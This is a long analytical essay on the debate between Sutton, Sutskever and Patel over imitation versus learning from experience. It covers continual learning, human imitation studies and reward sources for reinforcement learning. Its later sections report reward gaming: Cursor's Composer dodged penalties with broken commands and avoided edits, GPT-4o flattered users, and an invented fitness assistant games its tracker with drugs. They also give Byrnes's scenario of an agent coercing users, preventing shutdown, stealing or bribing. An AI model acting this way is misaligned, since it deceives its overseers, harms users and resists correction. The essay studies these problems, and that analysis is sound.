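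### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, raised a different problem in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from November 2025. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For example, a coding model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. Most people would expect a better career from a student who does well after only 100 hours. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on.

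Evolution could explain why people see and walk so well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

He thought value functions would help, because they could show that a line of reasoning was unpromising long before the final answer. But he expected them only to save computation, since training without them would reach the same result more slowly. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and described the years from about 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to another age of research.

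Sutton also thinks current methods generalise badly. He argues that gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems, but if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours the one that works on new problems. Patel cited models' progress from simple sums to unseen olympiad problems. Sutton answered that a model may have found the only solution that fits them all, which he doesn't count as generalisation. That reply makes his claim hard to test on mathematics. Software design is a fairer test because many designs meet the same specification, and Patel reported that models were getting better at choosing designs that developers like.

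Sutskever doesn't share Sutton's view of the starting point. He allowed for a different kind of pretraining, and he imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after release. He would not describe the method he has in mind. A commentator in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) guesses that his company has no great ideas its rivals lack, and that the secrecy conveniently hides this.

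A week later, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the laboratories' approach would be doomed if a system that learns like a person were close. The laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, but such a system could pick up these skills at work.

### Sutton and Javed in 2026

In 2026, Sutton restated his position alongside Javed, with whom he had founded the company Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but says that skilled use of language is only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He doesn't explain how he arrived at this share, which depends on what one means by intelligence. One contributor to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thinks much of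 the earlier interview went wrong because, when discussing intelligence, Patel had science, mathematics and engineering in mind and Sutton had infants.

Sutton and Javed are more accepting of human data than Sutton had sounded in 2025. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is over what happens afterwards, when the weights stop changing. Sutton says that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". They accept the coding company Cursor's Tab and Composer models as examples of continual learning, or learning during use, because Cursor updates the models' weights using data from its users. Javed complains that Cursor pools data from many people, so a user can't teach a personal copy something specific.

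But Javed doesn't think developers can add continual learning to an existing language model. The algorithms he and Sutton favour learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so developers would have to train a new model with them from the beginning. This version of the starting-point claim is much narrower, since it rules out building on today's trained models but would allow a new network that begins by training on internet text.

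Sutton calls synthetic data, the text and simulated tasks that laboratories generate to supplement human data, "a big mistake". He argues that any program generating such data is tiny compared with the world and will get things wrong. Javed adds that people still have to judge which synthetic data is good. To teach a drone in simulation to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out the right simulation, but the drone could learn from its own flights instead. Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that several self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that their engineers had to keep finding and fixing differences between the simulator and the road. He proposes that agents learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

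This argument is strong for drones but weak for mathematics. AlphaProof could learn even from mistranslated problems because Lean checked every proof. Sutton puts mathematics and games in a separate category, since people already know their rules. He goes too far in saying that no system learns a model and then plans with it, since MuZero and V-JEPA 2 both do. Javed's amended claim, that no system does so with abstractions it discovered itself, is harder to refute.

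### Forgetting and continual backpropagation

Naive updating causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network already knew. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two weights, one of which also supports an older skill, and a new example requires the sum to rise by 1. If both weights have the same step size (how far training moves a weight for a given error), each rises by 0.5 and the older skill suffers. If the older skill's weight has a step size 1/99 as large as the other's, it rises by only 0.01. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" if each weight has its own step size and the network learns those sizes.

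The second obstacle is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues found that many of a network's units, its neuron-like parts, become inactive or duplicate one another during long training. Training with standard backpropagation, the usual way of computing how each weight should change, starts with random weights but adds no new variety afterwards.

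Continual backpropagation does. After each training step, it updates a usefulness score u for every unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum covers its outgoing weights to the next layer. A unit that is usually silent, or that the next layer mostly ignores, gets a low score. Occasionally the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't immediately disturb the network. New units are exempt from replacement for a while, because they start with a score of zero. In one experiment a layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001 per step, so the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

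Dohare and colleagues tested this on a long series of picture-sorting tasks, each with a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses. Ordinary networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. Networks with continual backpropagation kept their ability to learn. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by RL. With the standard algorithm, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, even though its surroundings had not changed. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

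A simpler remedy, the penalty on large weights, was enough by itself to preserve learning on the picture pairs but was less effective for the robot. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proposes another remedy, based on evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that larger linear networks kept adapting better, while ordinary deep networks struggled. But linear networks can represent only linear relationships, so they can't simply replace ordinary ones.

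None of this yet shows that Sutton and Javed can build the learner they describe. Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In a test on scrambled images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. In another test, which introduced new categories of picture five at a time, they kept training the network on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the results. The published evidence therefore supports a cure for loss of plasticity in fairly small networks. Sutton's claim about forgetting rests mainly on the separate step sizes, and he describes combining the two methods well as work for the next couple of years.

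### Results that would count against each side

Most of Sutton's 2025 argument could be refuted if an agent built on a pretrained language model learned a job from its own work over many months, as a new employee does, without losing its other skills. If its developers had started from an existing model instead of training a new one, that would also count against Javed's narrower claim. Higher scores on tasks with checkable answers would not be enough, since Sutton already accepts that a model can have a goal in mathematics.

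The opposite result would be an agent that began without human text and overtook a pretrained one outside games, with the same learning algorithm and amount of experience. Go did not provide this comparison, because AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master differed in more than their starting data. Karpathy defends pretraining as the practical way to get started, so an agent that learned ordinary office work from scratch at an affordable cost would undermine his case even if pretrained agents were still better.

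If a model with fixed weights and good notes did as well on a long, changing job as one that updated its weights, the big world hypothesis, Sutton's strongest reason for continual learning, would apply to far fewer tasks than he thinks. Sutskever's claim would be doubtful if heavy training on programming contests alone improved a model's ability to maintain real software as much as it improves that of a person with the same contest results.

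## Do people learn by copying or by trying?

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so both sides of the dispute cite how people learn. In the 2025 interview, Patel said that children start by imitating those around them, for instance by trying to make the sounds their mother makes. Sutton pointed to the first six months, when he sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone giving them examples of how to do either.

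Sutton claims that supervised learning, which is learning from examples of the right action, does not happen in nature. He says animals learn to predict what will happen and learn by trying things and seeing the consequences, but he knows of no basic animal learning process called imitation. He treats school as a late human exception that should not guide theories of learning, since squirrels learn about the world without it. He says anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is "a small veneer on the surface".

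Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the Moon, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing meat that won't poison anyone. Henrich argues that nobody could work out the whole procedure alone, so each generation has to imitate its elders and then perhaps improve on what they did. Sutton agreed but considered imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

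Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* gives an example that is harder for Sutton to explain. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but leaves enough poison to cause disease after years of eating it. A cook who tested each step by its consequences would probably drop the slow ones and do worse than a cook who copied them all.

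### Needless steps

If Henrich is right, people should tend to copy steps whose purpose they can't see. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 children aged three and four at Scottish nurseries. A demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where it reached a reward. One box was clear, so observers could see that the first step did nothing, and the other was opaque. Each chimpanzee and child had three attempts with one box and then three with the other.

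| Group | Top-hole insertions, opaque box | Top-hole insertions, clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The figures are median shares of all stick insertions. Chimpanzees copied the useless step mainly when they could not tell it was useless. Children copied it either way, even though the demonstrator had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker reward and had left the room.

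Children of this age can recognise irrelevant actions. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, three-year-olds left out a step if the adult had said "Oops" after it. Horner and Whiten therefore suggest that children assume an adult's deliberate actions have a purpose. That habit wastes time with a clear box but would help a child learning to prepare manioc.

The sample was small, and the difference between the species depends on what counts as copying. Some researchers object that poking sticks into holes comes naturally to chimpanzees, so the animals may have learned only where to poke. But the children's behaviour is hard to dismiss as one of the "extreme cases" that Sutton allowed for, because they were ordinary four-year-olds doing a simple task.

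### Newborns

Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* that babies between 12 and 21 days old copied facial and hand gestures. A baby can't see its own face, so the result would mean that people are born able to match a movement they see to one they feel.

The largest test of whether newborns can imitate found no evidence that they do. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 babies and showed them 11 displays, such as a protruding tongue, a happy face and a box opening, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Earlier studies had often compared only how babies responded to a tongue and to an open mouth. On that comparison, these babies also seemed to imitate at one and nine weeks, but they stuck out their tongues about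 as often at a happy face. Across nine gestures and four ages, babies never made a gesture significantly more often after seeing it than after seeing every one of the other displays.

Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2017 and concluded that the babies did imitate tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis statistically liberal. It also reports that differences in how much newborns appeared to imitate did not predict their early social cognitive behaviour, which is a problem for the theory that newborn imitation is the foundation of social understanding. Oostenbroek and colleagues think imitation may first appear at six to eight months, which would make Sutton right about the first six months. Heyes's commentary on their results, *Imitation* (2016), concludes that people learn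 to imitate.

If so, imitation may itself grow out of more general kinds of learning. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a simple mechanism for learning from reward can explain many of the rules people follow when copying, such as copying the majority or whoever is successful. This supports Sutton's view of how the ability to imitate arises, though that ability could still matter once a child has it.

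### Copying a result and finding the movements

A learner can copy a target and still have to find by trial the muscle movements that produce it. Sutton came close to this distinction, which would have clarified the exchange, when he said that infants may want to make the same sounds as their parents but have no examples of the actions that produce them. A child who hears the word "ball" knows what sound to aim for but can't see most of what the speaker's tongue and throat are doing, so the child has to babble, listen and adjust. Young zebra finches similarly memorise an adult's song and then practise for weeks until their own song resembles it.

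The psychologists Horner and Whiten make a related distinction between "emulation", which is reproducing the result of an action in one's own way, and "imitation", which is reproducing the technique too. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports that chimpanzees mainly emulated, while children often imitated. Even a child who imitates copies only the visible part of the action and must discover how hard to push. Patel was describing where a learner's target comes from, and Sutton how the learner reaches it.

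A language model that copies text outputs tokens, so a record of what a person wrote is also a record of exactly what the model should output. A recording of a person's movements, however, doesn't include the commands a robot would need to reproduce them. This is one reason developers record demonstrations by remote control, which captures both the commands and the movements.

But a finished text leaves out most of the process that produced it. A published proof usually omits the failed attempts, so a model that copies proofs learns what a good one looks like without seeing how the author found it. Although DeepSeek's R1-Zero had seen many such texts in pretraining, it still had to develop its longer reasoning largely by trial, like the child who knows the word but not the movements.

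Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, accepts that nature probably gives animals no labelled examples. He argues that brains may construct something very similar by predicting the next moment of experience and then comparing the prediction with what happens. Dopamine signals in mammals also track the difference between expected and actual reward, much like the errors used to train TD-Gammon.

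Sutton accepts that animals learn by prediction, so he disagrees with how language models use their predictions. A child who guesses the next word of a parent's sentence is learning what the parent will do. A language model learns from the same kind of guess, but then uses its predictions of other people's words to choose its own.

### Why copying pays only when someone explores

Copying saves the learner from mistakes that others have already made, but it can also spread outdated or mistaken habits. The organisers of a computer tournament offered 10,000 euros for the best strategy, to find out when copying is worthwhile. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) reports the results for the 104 entries.

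Each simulated agent could learn up to 100 behaviours, whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round it could try an unfamiliar behaviour and learn its exact payoff, watch other agents and learn, with some error, what they did and what it earned them, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned a payoff. Agents with higher average payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

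Most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and experiment would win. The winning strategy, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, learned almost entirely by watching. When the organisers altered it so that it could learn only by experiment, it came last. (Lillicrap later helped develop AlphaGo Zero.)

Copying paid because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones. If the average payoff is m, the best of n behaviours chosen at random pays on average

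m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

If behaviours have an average payoff of 10, an agent that tries an unfamiliar one can expect a payoff of 10. An agent that already knows three behaviours and uses the best can expect about 18. Anyone watching that agent benefits because it has already chosen the best behaviour it knows. Copying did badly in simulations that removed this selection.

Human text has been through a similar selection, because people are more likely to publish a proof that works than their failed attempts. This selection helps explain why learning from text is so efficient, and its benefit is separate from that of removing random errors by majority vote.

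The tournament also showed a drawback of copying. The better a strategy did against its rivals, the less its users tended to earn when everyone in the population used it. When everyone used a strategy that learned only by copying, earnings could stay high only because agents sometimes copied the wrong behaviour by accident, which introduced new behaviours. Rendell and colleagues describe heavy copiers as having a parasitic effect, since they do well by using other agents' discoveries.

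Economists call it a free-rider problem when people explore too little because they can watch others explore. According to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, theory predicts this behavior, but experiments have given mixed results. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups found people copying less than would have maximized their payoffs.

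People may copy more when others' work is easy to see and its quality is easy to measure. In the programming contests described in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, every entry after the first reused at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8 per cent of entries were at least half new. Half of all entries were nearly identical to the current leader's code.

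A machine trained only to reproduce human text is like the tournament's heavy copiers. It can do very well because billions of people have tried things and recorded what worked. But it adds little that is new, and if people stopped experimenting and relied on its answers, the stock of discoveries would stop growing. Its occasional odd outputs could serve the same purpose as the tournament's copying errors, but only if somebody tests them and keeps the good ones, which is itself trial and error.

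### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Copying and trying can also work together in a group whose members don't understand what they are improving. Researchers in Lille gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The weights could be arranged in 20,736 ways. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts. Everyone except the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds.

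The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person in each chain to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. When shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which in each pair would be faster, the first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, where guessing would give about 3.3.

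In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at a similar rate. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two principles involved understood that principle better and the other worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A copied explanation can therefore limit exploration, much as Silver and Sutton expect inherited human ideas to limit a machine.

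The experiment supports Henrich's claim that a group can improve a technique without understanding it. It does not show that a chain of five people does better than one person with 25 attempts, because no student had 25 attempts. The students also did more than copy, since each tested new arrangements and saw how fast the wheel went. If each student had only reproduced the best wheel they inherited, speeds would have stopped improving after the first person.

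### What children discover

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik uses the difference between copying and exploring to classify language models. In "Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation", a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she argued that language models, like writing, libraries and internet search, are technologies for passing on what people have already found out. Children also learn from other people, but they investigate the world directly too.

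Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot with a round base. Most children and adults picked the teapot. The language models were about as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but most were worse at finding the new use. GPT-4 came fairly close to people's performance.

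Some experiments used a box that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Sometimes one object is enough, and sometimes the box needs two together. Children could discover which rule applied by playing with the box, but early language models did not reliably infer it from a record of the children's play.

These results come from models from 2022 and 2023, which learned mostly by imitation. Models since trained by trial and error proved new theorems in 2026, so innovation no longer separates people from machines in mathematics. Gopnik's description still fits what a model learns from text, but not what it learns from its own attempts.

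Cultural transmission may also help the learner more than Sutton's image of a veneer suggests. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language contains thousands of ideas that are easy to learn but hard to invent. Few people could invent words for exact numbers, and people who grow up without such words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. Deaf children who don't learn a conventional sign language have difficulty with some tasks that involve space or other people's thoughts. Lupyan and colleagues predict that an AI trained without language would struggle with analogy and other abilities that are more distinctively human.

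Brain imaging somewhat supports the opposite view, because the brain's language areas are largely inactive while people do arithmetic or reason about what others think. Lupyan and colleagues reply that someone may need language to develop an ability and later use it without those areas. The evidence about children supports their reply, though it can't show how much a machine would gain from language if it had other sources of data.

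### Copying weights

A developer can duplicate all of a network's weights exactly, but no animal can copy what another has learned so directly. A person learning a skill from someone else has to reconstruct it from demonstration, speech or writing. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that future developers will copy an experienced agent and let the copy continue learning, rather than make every robot learn from scratch or spend huge sums retraining it on the internet.

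This answers part of the practical objection to learning from experience. One agent might need millions of attempts to learn a job, but its developers would have to run them only once. It also weakens the comparison with squirrels, since a young squirrel has to learn for itself where to find food, while a new robot could start with everything an earlier robot knew.

Agents that can be copied exactly still need to explore. The copies inherit the first agent's mistakes along with its skills, and identical agents in similar situations will tend to try the same things. Exact copying would also eliminate the copying errors that introduced new behaviours in the tournament, so new skills would have to come from what each copy did and encountered afterwards. Developers would then need to combine what thousands of copies had learned separately, which is harder than duplicating one of them.

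## 2017 to 2026: where rewards come from when answers cannot be checked

Proof checkers and software tests can supply the reward for reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics and much of programming, but no program can check a summary, medical advice or how a company is run. For such tasks, developers have instead tried rewards based on people's comparisons of answers, another model's grading against a rubric, the outcomes of real events, and users' behaviour.

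### Comparisons by people

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't demonstrate or describe in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r so that

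P(person prefers A to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the network predicts that a person will choose A 73 per cent of the time. When people choose differently, training adjusts the scores. Meanwhile the agent practises with the predicted score as its reward, and people compare clips of its latest behaviour.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that received the true reward. The method worked badly when people made all their comparisons at the start. In that case, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly.

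OpenAI applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The team first trained models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and used them for RL. People preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion weights to the Reddit users' summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the output of a model ten times as large that had only imitated those summaries 43 per cent of the time. Reddit users are not professional editors, but the result shows that training on human judgement can make a model outperform the people it imitated.

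When Stiennon and colleagues continued training, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's opinion of the summaries fell, until the two were negatively correlated. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels at every step. They used a large reward model in place of people, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They could then optimise against a small model and look up the "true" quality in the large one. In the simplest form of optimisation, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. True quality then followed

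gain in true quality = d (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence D between the new policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. RL followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

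Random errors in the reward model can't fully explain the fall, because under simple assumptions true quality would still rise, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better among the pairs that people compared, the reward model will keep favouring length even when answers become too long for readers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same explanation and propose giving more weight to the comparisons that most resemble the model's current answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

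Collecting more comparisons does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the gain over the starting model can't exceed roughly

σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence that developers allow, σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that suit a given question. If K is large and p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41 per cent. The proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, which real answers are not, but the formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. It describes improvement from one fixed starting model. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the improved model and start again, as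 Christiano and colleagues did throughout training.

Human judges can also be wrong, which none of these experiments with stand-in judges captures. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Rubrics graded by another model

A rubric scores an answer against a checklist instead of comparing it with another answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for grading answers to each medical or scientific question, based on an expert-level reference answer. A second model then judged which criteria an answer met. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

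Suppose somebody asks about chest pain. The rubric might require telling them to call an ambulance (weight 1.0), asking about other symptoms (0.7), explaining possible causes (0.3) and not suggesting home remedies (0.9). An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark worked better than the weighted sum.

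Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| RL, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, judge uses a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

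Imitation did worst, although the examples came from experts. The comparison somewhat favours rubrics because HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, which physicians wrote. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over the plain mark out of 10 was only about 7 per cent.

A rubric does not penalize errors that its criteria miss. If no criterion covers drug interactions, the chest-pain answer can recommend a dangerous combination without losing points, and training will not discourage it. Gunjal and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they used one generic list of criteria for every question. The list missed what mattered in particular cases, and the trained model did worse.

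Rubrics are also useful when answers can be checked. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), they can penalise bogus steps in a mathematical argument that still reaches the right answer. Training with checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better than training with either alone. Researchers are also extending rubrics to agents that take many steps. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use experts' feedback to supply denser rewards than a single score at the end.

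### Outcomes of real events

The reward for a forecast can come from the event itself. The model gives a probability p, and once the outcome o is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) it receives −(p − o)², the negative of a measure called the Brier score. If the event's real chance is q, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

This is highest when p equals q, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used outcomes to train a model with 14 billion weights on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and related news headlines. It matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy, and its probabilities were much better calibrated. They estimated that bets based on its forecasts would have returned more than 10 per cent.

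A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an average squared error only 0.01 lower than a forecast of 0.6, and it scores worse in the three cases in ten where the event doesn't happen. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 such questions. Developers can get many outcomes quickly by using questions about the past, but the answers may already be in the model's training data. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that later information can leak in even through searches restricted to older pages.

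This reward also trains only prediction. A model can learn from it to estimate whether a product launch will succeed, but not how to make it succeed.

### What users do

Cursor, the coding company whose models Sutton and Javed accept as examples of continual learning, gets a reward within moments of each action. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

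0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent when the chance is below a quarter. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying the two figures gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the improvement consisted mostly of fewer interruptions.

Cursor then used the approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. Developers can simulate the computer an agent works on, but it is much harder to simulate the person giving it instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by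 3.13 per cent.

Composer also learned two ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor argues that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because a cheat that annoys customers in effect alerts Cursor to the problem.

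That argument is weaker when customers like the result of the cheating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

### Opinions in advance and measured consequences

Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert's advance opinion from a measured consequence, and these four substitutes differ in which one they reward. Most rewards from comparisons and rubrics are advance opinions, while an election forecast is scored against the result, whatever anyone thought of the forecast. User behaviour falls in between. A programmer accepts a suggestion before running the code, so acceptance is an opinion, but an edit that survives in the project for weeks has passed some test of use. Summaries are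 harder to classify. Their purpose is to inform a reader, so a reader who knows the original post can judge most of the consequence on the spot, which may be why comparisons worked so well for them.

Judging an answer before seeing its results has practical advantages that Silver and Sutton don't mention. The judgment is available immediately and applies to one answer at a time. Outcomes are harder to attribute to a particular answer. For example, a user's heart rate may fall because of the agent's advice or because the user has given up coffee.

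Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network compute the reward from measurements in a way that users can direct. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and if the user asks for help with Spanish, it might be an exam result. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network to reward the signals that lead to satisfaction. In this method, which they call bi-level optimisation, the agent learns mostly from plentiful measurements at the lower level, while a small amount of human feedback corrects the choice of measurements at the upper level.

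### A fitness assistant that games its reward

Suppose the network begins with this daily reward for a fitness assistant (the numbers are invented):

r = 0.4 × steps/10,000 + 0.3 × hours asleep/8 + 0.3 × (80 − resting heart rate)/20

Without a limit on each part, 40,000 steps would earn 1.6 from steps alone, so the designers cap each fraction at 1.

| What happens | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward |
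|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 5,000 | 6 hours | 73 | 0.53 |
| Three months of walking and earlier nights | 9,000 | 7.2 hours | 66 | 0.84 |
| No change, but a machine shakes the step tracker | 10,000 | 6 hours | 73 | 0.73 |
| Shaken tracker, sleeping pills and a beta-blocker | 10,000 | 8 hours | 60 | 1.00 |

Because of the cap, shaking the tracker by itself earns less reward than real exercise. But beta-blockers slow the heart and sleeping pills lengthen sleep, so the combination in the last row earns the maximum reward without making the user fitter.

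Now the user complains of feeling groggy, and the network cuts the weight on sleep to 0.1 and raises the other two to 0.45. Three months of real exercise earn 0.81, while shaking the tracker and taking the beta-blocker, without the pills, earns 0.98. No set of positive weights can reverse this order, because the user in the last row does better than the exerciser on every signal. To fix the reward, the network needs a signal that the tricks don't improve, such as how fast the user can run a kilometre.

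An assistant that can only talk doesn't have to plan any of this. If it tries many pieces of advice on thousands of users, training will reinforce whichever advice raises the readings, perhaps to wear the tracker while stirring a pot, lie in bed longer, or ask a doctor about beta-blockers.

### Byrnes's objection and the possible replies

In 2025 Steven Byrnes extended the example of the shaken tracker. An assistant could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, he argued, but a capable enough one would earn more reward by forcing the user to exercise without end and preventing anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results in five years' time could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner. Byrnes wrote that choosing among many combinations of such signals does not help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, and he called the range of options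 a "100-dimensional snake pit". Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to obtain positive feedback, by pressuring the user if necessary.

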